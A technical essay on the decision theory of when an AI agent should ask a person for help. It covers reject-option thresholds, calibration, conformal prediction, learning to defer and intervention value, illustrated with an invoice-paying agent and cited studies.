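C. K. Chow developed this rule in papers from 1957 and 1970 on systems that could decline to classify an input instead of guessing. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most later work on this "reject option" to those papers. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, Chow's rule rejects an input when its most probable class has a probability below 1 − *c*. The rule doesn't need an exact probability, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*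 (2020) points out. If *c* is 0.2, a system that knows its chance of being right is above 0.8 can classify the input without working out whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Getting the costs right

Chow's rule is a special case of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. Approving a legitimate transaction earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction once the probability of fraud passes about 3.8%, and a $100 transaction once it passes about 15%.

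Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known loan dataset came with a table that assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank's cash flow is the same whenever it refuses a loan, so the two entries should be equal. Someone designing an invoice agent could make the same mistake by assigning a cost to unnecessary questions but none to necessary ones, even though the director spends the same time answering both. At a cost ratio of 4, this mistake would raise the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80, and the agent would ask too often.

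### When the person can be wrong too

So far the person has always given the right answer. If the person is wrong with probability *h*, asking costs *c* + *hw* on average, and the agent should ask when:

*p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*w*

The threshold falls by *h*, so at a cost ratio of 4, a person who is wrong 10% of the time lowers it from 0.75 to 0.65. This means the agent should ask when the person's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than *c*/*w*.

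Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger one. Handing over also saves the cost of finishing the task, which raises the threshold slightly. If the remaining work would cost $5 and an error $100, the threshold rises by 0.05. But waiting can be worthwhile, because the next step may show whether the small model is on the right track. Shaikh's full solution includes the value of waiting, so the threshold changes from step to step.

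Shaikh assumes that the stronger model's accuracy doesn't depend on how well the first one does. This is doubtful for people as well as models, since a bill that confuses the agent may also confuse the director. The director's error rate over all bills would then underestimate how often the director gets wrong the bills that the agent asks about.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows the expert's accuracy to differ from case to case. If asking carries no penalty, the ideal system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. The expert may have information that the model lacks, just as the director may remember a flood that isn't in the files. The system learns where the expert is reliable from examples of the expert's decisions, which is a problem for novel cases. When the first court order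 arrives, the firm has no record of how well the director handles court orders.

People may well make more mistakes in novel cases too. Suppose the director is wrong about 5% of ordinary bills but would be wrong about 30% of court orders. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold falls from 0.93 for ordinary bills to 0.68 for court orders. But the agent's own accuracy has probably fallen further than the director's. If it has only a 40% chance of being right about the court order, it should still ask.

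It may do better to ask someone else. Suppose a mistake over the court order would cost $5,000:

| Who decides | Cost of asking | Chance of error | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | $0 | 60% | $3,000 |
| The finance director | $20 | 30% | $1,520 |
| A lawyer | $200 | 5% | $450 |

The lawyer charges ten times as much as the director's time is worth, and is still the cheapest choice.

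### When the agent misjudges its own accuracy

The agent compares the threshold with its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If it overstates its accuracy by 0.15, then at a threshold of 0.75 it keeps acting until its true accuracy falls below 0.60. At 0.60, acting costs 0.4*w* on average, which is 1.6 times the cost of asking if an error costs 4 times as much as a question. If the agent instead understates its accuracy by 0.15, it asks whenever its true accuracy is below 0.90. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction.

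A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. The firm could raise the first agent's threshold to 0.90, and the agent would then stop at a true accuracy of 0.75. Elkan recommends a similar remedy for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple statistical models that usually rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The user finds the best cutoff by experiment instead of trusting the probabilities. Each model needs its own correction. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of their 304 combinations of model and type of case, but some models were mostly underconfident. Models also differ widely in the thresholds they apply in practice.

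### Calibrated on average, overconfident in novel cases

No single correction works if the agent's bias differs between familiar and novel cases. Suppose 98% of an agent's cases are familiar and it gets 95% of them right. The other 2% are novel, and it gets only 40% of those right. It reports a confidence of 0.94 every time. For 10,000 bills, the figures are:

| Bills | Number | Reported confidence | Actual accuracy | Errors if the agent never asks |
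|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,800 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 490 |
| Novel | 200 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.939 | 610 |

The agent is calibrated overall, but it overstates its accuracy on novel bills by 54 percentage points. If an error costs $80 and a question costs $20, a ratio of 4, the agent should ask about all 200 novel bills, but it asks about none. Paying them without asking costs $9,600 in errors, while asking about them all would cost $4,000, assuming the person answers correctly.

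Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the agent gives every bill the same score. At a cost ratio of 18, for example, the threshold is about 0.944 and the agent would ask about all 10,000 bills, although it should pay the 9,800 familiar ones without asking.

This is an extreme version of the offsetting errors that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in GPT-5-mini. Averaging over all steps can likewise hide the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues measured. Shaikh proves a limit on how much an imperfect estimate of success can add to the loss from a decision. This limit shrinks as the estimate's calibration improves, and Shaikh concludes that improving the estimate helps more than using a more sophisticated decision rule.

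The firm can do better by measuring accuracy separately for familiar and novel bills, using a count of past encounters to tell them apart. It will have few novel bills to measure, only about 20 of the 1,000 it handles each month. An accuracy of 40% measured on 20 bills has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. That whole range is below the 75% threshold, so a month of data would be enough for the firm to decide that the agent should ask about novel bills.

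### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past results without requiring the agent's probabilities to be calibrated. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed the method, which dates from the late 1990s. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. An agent can use it as follows:

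1. Collect 99 past cases in which the right action is known. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means the model thought the right action unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. In a new case, keep every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3, which is 1 minus 0.7.
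4. If exactly one action remains, take it. Otherwise, ask.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new case is of the same sort as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, step 3 keeps the right action. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but step 3 then keeps more actions and the agent asks for help more often.

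Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to robots that follow spoken-style instructions. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five by letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If both bowls remain in the set, the robot asks which one to use. The researchers typically calibrated the system on 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label.

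A robot's early actions affect what it encounters later, so the steps of one task can't be treated as independent samples from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues instead treat the whole task as one sample and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been told. The target success rate was 75%:

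| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated sets of options | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came very close to its target and asked less than the alternative, but it still asked in nearly every task. It used PaLM-2L, a language model that is now several years old. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, replacing PaLM-2L with the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the share of tasks in which KnowNo asked a question from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at 87%.

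The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the robot with PaLM-2L planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

A higher required success rate produces larger sets and so more questions. To reduce the number of questions, *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model with a penalty that applies when the set contains both the right action and a rival. This teaches the model to separate the two more clearly, and the paper reports fewer requests for help than with other training methods.

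### What the guarantee covers

An agent whose sets contain the right answer 90% of the time can still be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it has to choose between paying and holding each of 1,000 bills. About 100 of its sets will miss the right answer. If 600 sets contain both options, they can't miss it, so all the misses are among the other 400. If each of those contains one option, the agent acts alone on 400 bills and gets about 25% of them wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the correct error rate for such cases and show that several earlier papers used wrong formulas.

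The guarantee doesn't depend on costs either. It sets the same limit on how often the right action is missing, whether the mistake would cost $80 or $19,000. A firm that wants fewer expensive mistakes has to choose a stricter level for the decisions that risk them.

Conformal prediction can sometimes distinguish two reasons for asking. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls them ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. An input is ambiguous if it fits more than one answer. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues match ambiguity to a prediction set with two answers and novelty to an empty set.

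Suppose the agent scores each bill by how much it differs from past bills that led to the same decision. When it tests "pay" for the court order, the court order scores higher than all 99 past cases, so only 1 of the 100 cases (1%), the court order itself, scores at least that high. The same happens with "hold". If the agent drops any answer for which this share is 5% or less, it drops both, which leaves the set empty, so it asks.

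This depends on the score. If the agent used the language model's own confidence, as KnowNo does, and the model was confidently wrong about the court order, only one answer would remain and the agent would act on it.

### When the next case is unlike the earlier ones

The argument about ranks requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but an unprecedented situation breaks it. If a fraudster takes over a supplier's email after the firm has collected its 99 calibration cases, the fraudulent bill can only come after them. Its score is then no longer equally likely to take any rank. It might rank last every time, so the 90% guarantee would not apply to it.

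Exchangeability isn't enough to protect novel cases either, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 2% of bills are novel and appear at random among both the calibration cases and the new ones. If the set contained the right action for 92% of familiar bills and for none of the novel ones, it would still contain the right action for 90% of all bills.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the method after each result. The system uses a working error rate, which it updates like this:

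new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it to 10.05%. Nine successes offset one miss, so the miss rate settles at the target.

Gibbs and Candès tested this on predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction sets with a fixed error rate failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adaptive sets stayed close to 90% correct on average over two years.

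The update depends on whether each set contained the right answer. When an invoice agent pays a bill without asking, it often won't find this out. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) adapt the method to occasional feedback by giving each response more weight when responses are rarer. If a person responds in one case out of ten, each response can count ten times as much. They tested it on a robot arm that had learned to wipe away a drawing in a straight line. When the person teaching it switched to a zigzag, the robot became less certain and asked for more help, so it learned the new movement faster than with an earlier method.

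Adapting the threshold can make a system less accurate when nothing has changed. Even with the ideal threshold and a 10% error rate, the number of errors in 10,000 cases varies around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. If a designer requires the total to stay much closer to 1,000 than that, the system has to make its prediction sets too large after a run of bad luck and too small after a run of good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can keep the total within a fixed multiple of the square root of the number of cases from its target and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are stable. Any tighter limit makes the method less accurate.

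Adaptive methods recover the target error rate only as a long-run average. Gibbs and Candès prove that, with the settings above and whatever the data, the observed error rate after *T* cases differs from the target by at most 181/*T*. After 1,000 bills, the limit is 18 percentage points. Bringing it down to one point takes about 18,000 bills, or a year and a half at this firm. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods that don't require knowing how large the change is, but these still apply to a series of cases rather than to each one.

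For a single case, 181/*T* is 181, but an error rate can't be more than 1, so the limit doesn't protect against the first fraudulent bill. An agent could pay that bill, become more cautious, ask about a few dozen ordinary ones and still meet its 10% target for the year.

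## Estimating whether human help would change the outcome

A threshold on the agent's own chance of being right works well if human help is about equally useful in every case, but often it isn't. Suppose the invoice agent faces two problems, and for each it estimates a 90% chance that the firm will lose money if it carries on alone. In one, a letter has announced a supplier's new bank account and a payment is due this afternoon. The finance director can phone the supplier to check whether the letter is genuine. In the other, the agent sent the money to a fraudster last week, the bank can't recall it, and the agent is sending emails asking for it back. The director should be told, but probably can't recover the money either.

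Intervention value is the expected outcome if a person steps in, costs included. Its advantage is the difference between that value and the expected outcome if the agent continues. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and giving up 0, and asking costs 0.05:

| | Changed account | Lost payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the agent continues | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of success if a person steps in | 90% | 10% |
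| Value of continuing | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Intervention value | 0.75 | −0.85 |
| Advantage of intervention | 1.55 | −0.05 |
| Best action | Ask | Give up |

A rule that looks only at the risk of failure has to treat both cases the same way.

### Why recalibrating the score doesn't help

The usual recalibration methods turn a score into a more accurate probability but keep cases in the same order. Suppose three cases have failure scores of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and help would rescue only the first and third. No cutoff selects those two without the second. This is still true if recalibration changes the scores to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, because every cutoff on the new scale selects the same cases as some cutoff on the old one. Recalibration also can't separate two cases that had the same score.

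A failure score is enough when the advantage of intervening rises steadily with risk, because a threshold on risk is then the best rule, as Lin and colleagues point out. The cost-based threshold in the previous section meets this condition if the person is equally reliable in every case, because then only the agent's chance of being right varies.

### Running the alternatives

An ordinary log records what happened after the action the agent took, but not what would have happened if someone had helped. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, obtained the missing outcomes by replaying agents in simulated environments:

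1. Run the agent on a task and choose a point along the way.
2. Start the task again, repeat the agent's actions up to that point, and check that every step matches the original run.
3. From there, run each alternative separately: the agent continues, a helper takes over, or the task ends.
4. Record the score of each alternative.

Their main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with two small, older language models as agents. The scores were the same as in the table above, with an added penalty of 0.01 per step. The helper was the simulator's built-in expert planner, which finished the chore if that was still possible within the 20-step limit. Zhang and colleagues used these outcomes to train a controller, a small program that chooses among continuing, handing over and quitting. Once trained, the controller uses only what is known at that point, such as the step number,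 the last action and the agent's stated confidence, and does not run the alternatives.

They measured regret, which is how far the score of the chosen action falls below that of the best one. In the central comparison, they kept the inputs, the type of statistical model and the method of choosing cutoffs the same, and changed only what the model learned to predict. The last row needs a slightly different rule, because it compares two predictions. A second test took six points from each run, most of them in the middle of the task:

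| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The score if the agent continued | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the helper would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The advantage of intervening | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The score if the helper took over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores, compared with each other | 0.069 | 0.095 |

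Predicting the score the agent would get with help, instead of predicting failure, cut regret in the main test from 0.51 to 0.09. Predicting the advantage, or how much help improves the expected score, did slightly worse because it doesn't show when to give up. Help that improves the expected score from −0.9 to −0.4 has an advantage of 0.5, but giving up scores 0, which is better than either.

Predicting both scores is the safest design. In a further test where the planner stopped after only two or three steps, models that predicted a single quantity about the helper did worse on average than models that predicted failure. Only predicting both scores still reduced regret.

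Zhang and colleagues also tested recalibration directly. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, the best action was to hand over in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%, and the two kinds of case overlapped along the scale. Recalibrating the agent's stated confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. Regret stayed at 0.318 even with newly chosen cutoffs. (This test pooled the data differently, so its regret isn't comparable with the table.)

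### Fewer handoffs and more successes

The next test replaced the planner with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that was much stronger than the agents. On 300 unseen chores, the controller could decide after every step, and GPT-5.4 finished any task it received:

| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Abandoned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
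| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Decide from the risk of failure | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Decide from predicted outcomes with and without help | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |

The controller trained on the outcomes of help handed over fewer tasks and succeeded more often than the one that relied on failure risk. The average scores are less impressive, since quitting every task after one step would have scored −0.01, almost as good as the best policy. This is because a failure subtracts as much from the score as a success adds. Zhang and colleagues also can't separate the benefit of better handoffs from the benefit of quitting the right tasks.

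None of these tests used a person as the helper. The planner and GPT-5.4 were available immediately and took over the whole task. A finance director may take hours to answer, and may know things that aren't in any file. The experiments are good evidence for training on the outcomes of help, but a firm would need its own data to estimate how much a person's help is worth.

The gains also depended on the kind of help. On two sets of reasoning questions, the help was the same model working out its answer again with a tool. Regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394 on school mathematics and from 0.436 to 0.417 on questions that combine facts from several articles, and the second difference could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced this help with answers that were always correct, the gain rose from about 0.03 to 0.13 on mathematics but barely changed on the other questions.

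If the helper is always right, the agent can decide whether to ask using only its probability of failure, *p*. On these questions, correct help was worth 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for asking, and continuing was worth 1 − 1.5*p*, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 7%. Estimating intervention value matters most when the helper is good at some cases and poor at others, such as a finance director who knows the cleaning contract well but has never dealt with a court order.

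Uncertainty alone can also be a good basis for escalating when help is useful at almost any step. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model on ALFWorld passed about 15% of its decisions to GPT-5.2, choosing those where it was uncertain. With one uncertainty score, success rose from 68% to 81%, about the same as using GPT-5.2 for every step. But passing on randomly chosen decisions gave 77%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which decisions were passed on.

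Collecting the outcomes by running both the agent and the helper from each point took about twice as long as running the agent alone, though in a separate test, using a quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the gain. A firm can't replay real payments, so it would need a simulated payment system and a director willing to decide a sample of old cases.

### Accurate predictions, harmful interventions

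A good failure predictor can make an agent perform worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to watch agents at work and predict failure. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On a set of research questions, one version of this system reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%.

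Interventions rescue some tasks and spoil others. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils:

Change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial with household chores, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. This agent failed about 89% of the time, and warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 points in the full test. The agents failed much less often on the research questions. All the harm there came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded almost immediately. Even intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained just 4 to 8 points.

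These interventions gave the agent little information beyond the fact that something seemed wrong. A person can usually offer more, but can also spoil good work. Suppose 20 of the firm's 1,000 monthly bills would go wrong, and the director reviews all 1,000. If the director catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones, the review fixes 18 bills and blocks about 20 good ones. The review may still be worthwhile, since a blocked bill usually costs less than a fraudulent payment, but the firm should count both effects.

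### Learning where a person does better

Earlier research on learning to defer made the helper's accuracy part of the decision. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the version with human experts to 2018 work by David Madras and others. Mozannar and Sontag's rule defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also showed why training the model and the deferral rule together can be better.

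In one example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The model can separate two classes only with a straight line. If it trains alone, it has to fit both groups and does badly on both. If it trains together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. A firm could likewise train its agent mainly on routine bills and leave contract disputes to the director.

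Most of these methods treat each case as a single decision. In a long task, nobody knows what a person would have achieved by taking over at a given step unless someone did so, which is why Zhang and colleagues had to replay the runs.

### When more evidence is worth waiting for

An agent can also take another step before deciding whether to ask. Choosing when to stop gathering evidence and act is an optimal stopping problem. Suppose the invoice agent estimates a 70% chance that a bill is correct. A wrong payment costs $100, a question costs $20, and the director always answers correctly. Paying now would lose $30 on average, so asking is better.

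For $1, the agent could first search the files for a matching order. Say it would find one for 90% of correct bills and 10% of wrong ones:

| Result of the search | Probability | Chance that the bill is right | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an order | 66% | 95% | Pay | $4.55 |
| Finds nothing | 34% | 21% | Ask | $20 |

The average cost is $9.80, or $10.80 including the search, so searching first costs $9.20 less than asking at once. But if a wrong payment would cost $19,000, the agent would have to ask even after finding an order, because a 5% chance of error would still be too expensive. The search couldn't change the decision to ask, though it might help the director answer.

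Shaikh extends this comparison to many steps. Working backwards from the last step, the agent compares the loss from handing over now with the loss from taking one more step and then choosing as well as possible. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on the estimated chance of success. In a 40-step simulation where each step added little loss, the threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end and then jumped to 0.75. The full solution handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for a rule that ignored the value of waiting.

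Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. A small model wrote the code, and a larger one could take over. The AUROC of the small model's estimated chance of success rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so waiting improved the estimate. But handing over early saved computation. The system reached 75% accuracy with about as many tokens as the small model used alone, while one that waited for finished answers needed 41% more.

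### What the regret bound depends on

Shaikh gives a limit on the average extra cost of a poor estimate. At the threshold where asking and finishing alone cost the same, the limit is the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate possible from the same evidence. If an error costs $100 and the average gap is 0.05, the agent loses at most $5 per decision on average. At other thresholds, the limit has an extra term.

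The gap depends on how many past runs someone has marked as successes or failures, and halving its limit takes about four times as many. The proof assumes that the signals at different steps are independent once the final result is fixed, which Shaikh concedes is false for real language models.

Failures that look like successes do the most damage. In the simulation, Shaikh gave some failing runs the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failures with these misleading signals rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The agent also handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed help just as often.

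Shaikh's emphasis on calibration seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. They differ because Shaikh assumes that the helper is equally reliable on every task, so only the agent's own chance of success matters. This assumption was far off in the programming test, where the larger model solved 81% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the smaller model failed.

### The last reversible step

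In Shaikh's model, nothing the agent does before its final answer can cause harm, which is partly why the thresholds stay so low until the end. But an invoice agent may send money halfway through a task. Lin and colleagues note that help is worth most before the agent takes an irreversible action, because that action removes options the helper could have used.

Suppose the $100 bill in the example is in a batch that goes out automatically at noon, and the search might not finish in time. If the bill goes out unchecked, the expected loss is $30. Searching first is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the deadline is below about 46%. With a larger possible loss, the agent should search first only if that chance is much smaller, or take the bill out of the batch before searching.

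The method in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) compares two options at every step. It weighs the long-term result of deferring to a clinician now against that of following the automated policy for one more step, allowing for later deferrals in both cases. It can therefore defer before anything has gone wrong, if waiting another step would make the patient's long-term outcome worse.

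Waiting can also reduce the value of help by leaving the helper with a worse starting point. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had stronger models take over coding tasks from weaker ones, either with the full record of the weaker model's work or with only the files it had edited:

| Who did the task | Claude models, solved | GPT-5.6 models, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
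| Stronger model took over with the full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model took over with only the edited files | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

With the full record, the stronger model closed less than half of the gap. But in a test of web research with the GPT models, it closed 96% of the gap, presumably because the earlier searches were still useful. These results concern models, but a long, confident argument for the wrong conclusion could also mislead a person. It may be better to show the director the bill, the contract and the past payments first, and the agent's reasoning afterwards.

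### A case with no precedent

When the first court order arrives, the agent has no outcomes to learn from, replayed or otherwise. The 300 unseen chores in Zhang and colleagues' test were new examples of familiar types. Their controller predicts a score by averaging the outcomes of past cases with similar inputs. It would also produce a score for the court order, but that score would be based on ordinary bills and wouldn't show that the case was new.

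Running a trial first doesn't solve the problem of estimating whether human help would change the outcome of a rare kind of task. Vasudev and colleagues recommend using 50 to 100 tasks to measure how often intervention rescues a failing task and how often it spoils one that would have succeeded, but they call applying the results to a different kind of task "untested and likely unreliable". A firm that sees one court order in three years can't collect enough of them to run a separate trial.

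Joshi and colleagues avoid replay by learning a world model from records of past decisions. Their method draws many plausible versions of that model and counts how many favor deferring now over waiting. Where data are scarce, the versions' predictions differ, so the agent can at least detect its uncertainty. But if the designer's list of possible situations doesn't include a court order, none of the versions will either.

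The agent can still make a rough comparison. Under the rule in the previous section, if a lawyer charges $200 and the possible loss is $5,000, the agent should consult the lawyer when the lawyer's chance of being right is more than 4 percentage points higher than its own. Suppose the agent can only estimate its own chance at between 10% and 70% and the lawyer's at between 80% and 99%. Even in the least favorable case, the lawyer is 10 points more likely to be right, so the agent should consult the lawyer.

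If the ranges overlapped, this comparison might not settle the matter, but the agent could consider which action it can undo. Holding the payment for a day gives the agent time to ask and might cost a late fee, but the firm may be unable to recover money sent in breach of a court order.

The weak point is the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, which is least reliable when a case is new. If the agent wrongly put its chance of being right at 97%, it would calculate that the lawyer could be at most 2 points better and go ahead alone. The firm could guard against this by capping the estimate at, say, 70% whenever the agent has no record of a similar case.

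## Asking for help because a situation is unfamiliar

Capping an agent's confidence in cases without a precedent makes novelty a reason to ask for help, in addition to the estimated chance of error. This extra reason isn't obviously justified. Suppose an agent has two bills to pay, each for $100, and a wrong payment loses the whole amount. It has paid hundreds of bills like the first, and 90% of those payments were right, so paying the first bill loses $10 on average. It has never seen anything like the second, and thinks its chance of being right is equally likely to be 80% or 100%. The expected loss is therefore equally likely to be $20 or nothing, which also averages $10.

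Expected cost is proportional to the probability of error, so only the average of the possible probabilities matters. The agent knows much less about the second bill, but this makes no difference for a single decision. If asking a question costs $20, the agent should pay both bills without asking.

Treating novelty separately is justified only if unfamiliar cases differ from familiar ones in some other way. There are four possible differences: the agent's estimates may be biased, the possible loss may be unknown, the answer to the agent's question may be useful again, and many copies of the agent may make the same mistake.

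### Testing the four reasons

An agent's estimates are often too high where it has no experience, like the 94% confidence on novel bills in the earlier example. Even estimates that are right on average can mislead an agent that acts only on the high ones. Suppose the agent is right about 60% of unfamiliar bills, but it assigns its estimates at random, 40% to half of them and 80% to the other half. With a threshold of 75%, it pays the bills it rated at 80% and gets 40% of them wrong, instead of the 20% its estimate implies. This is a good reason for caution, but it would no longer apply if the agent's accuracy were measured separately on novel bills.

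Uncertainty about the size of a loss also averages out in principle. If a mistake has a 99% chance of costing $100 and a 1% chance of costing $1 million, the agent should count it as a loss of about $10,100. Nearly all of that figure comes from the rare large loss, but an agent with no experience of the situation can only guess how rare that loss is. In a familiar situation, the record limits how likely it can be. For example, after 1,000 similar payments without a disaster, a common rule of thumb puts the chance of one on the next payment below 0.3%. No calculation can replace a missing record, so this is a stronger reason to ask than bias is. Still, the mere possibility of a disaster isn't enough to justify a question, because one is conceivable with the courier's bill too.

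Ignorance matters most clearly when the agent can reuse an answer. Suppose two suppliers each bill $100 a month, and asking a question costs $20. Each of the first supplier's bills has a separate 10% chance of being wrong. The only doubt about the second supplier is whether its bank account is genuine, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't and every payment will be wrong. Over a year, paying either supplier without asking loses $120 on average. Asking about each of the first supplier's bills would cost $240, which is more than it could be expected to save, so the agent shouldn't ask. It should ask about the second supplier's account, because a single $20 question prevents the whole $120 expected loss.

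The advantage disappears if the agent would soon find out anyway. If the real supplier complained after the first missing payment, not asking would cost only $10 on average. Reuse also adds little for a court order that comes once in three years.

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent, and each receives the same new kind of bill for $100, which the agent has a 10% chance of getting wrong, losing the $100. If the errors are independent, the total loss will be close to $10,000. If all the copies reason alike, there is a 10% chance that they lose $100,000 and a 90% chance that they lose nothing. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, but shared mistakes still matter if one huge loss does more harm than many small ones, for example by bankrupting an insurer. They also matter if one person's answer can reach every copy, because asking a question that costs $20 then prevents an expected loss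 of $10,000.

An unfamiliar situation is a reason to ask for help mainly when the answer will be useful again or when the agent can't put a limit on the possible loss. Theorists have concentrated on irreparable losses.

### When one mistake can end everything

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input in each of a long series of rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, in that round. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each round has a high average payoff, but only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

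The agent never sees the payoffs, just as a payment that went through safely doesn't show how close it came to disaster. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus the agent's chance. As the number of rounds grows, both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should fall to zero.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm whose rate of asking for help falls to zero has regret approaching 1 in the worst case, meaning that the agent almost certainly fails to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.

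For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. With payoffs like those in the proof, a wrong action might carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Even so, the agent would have about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving all its mistakes.

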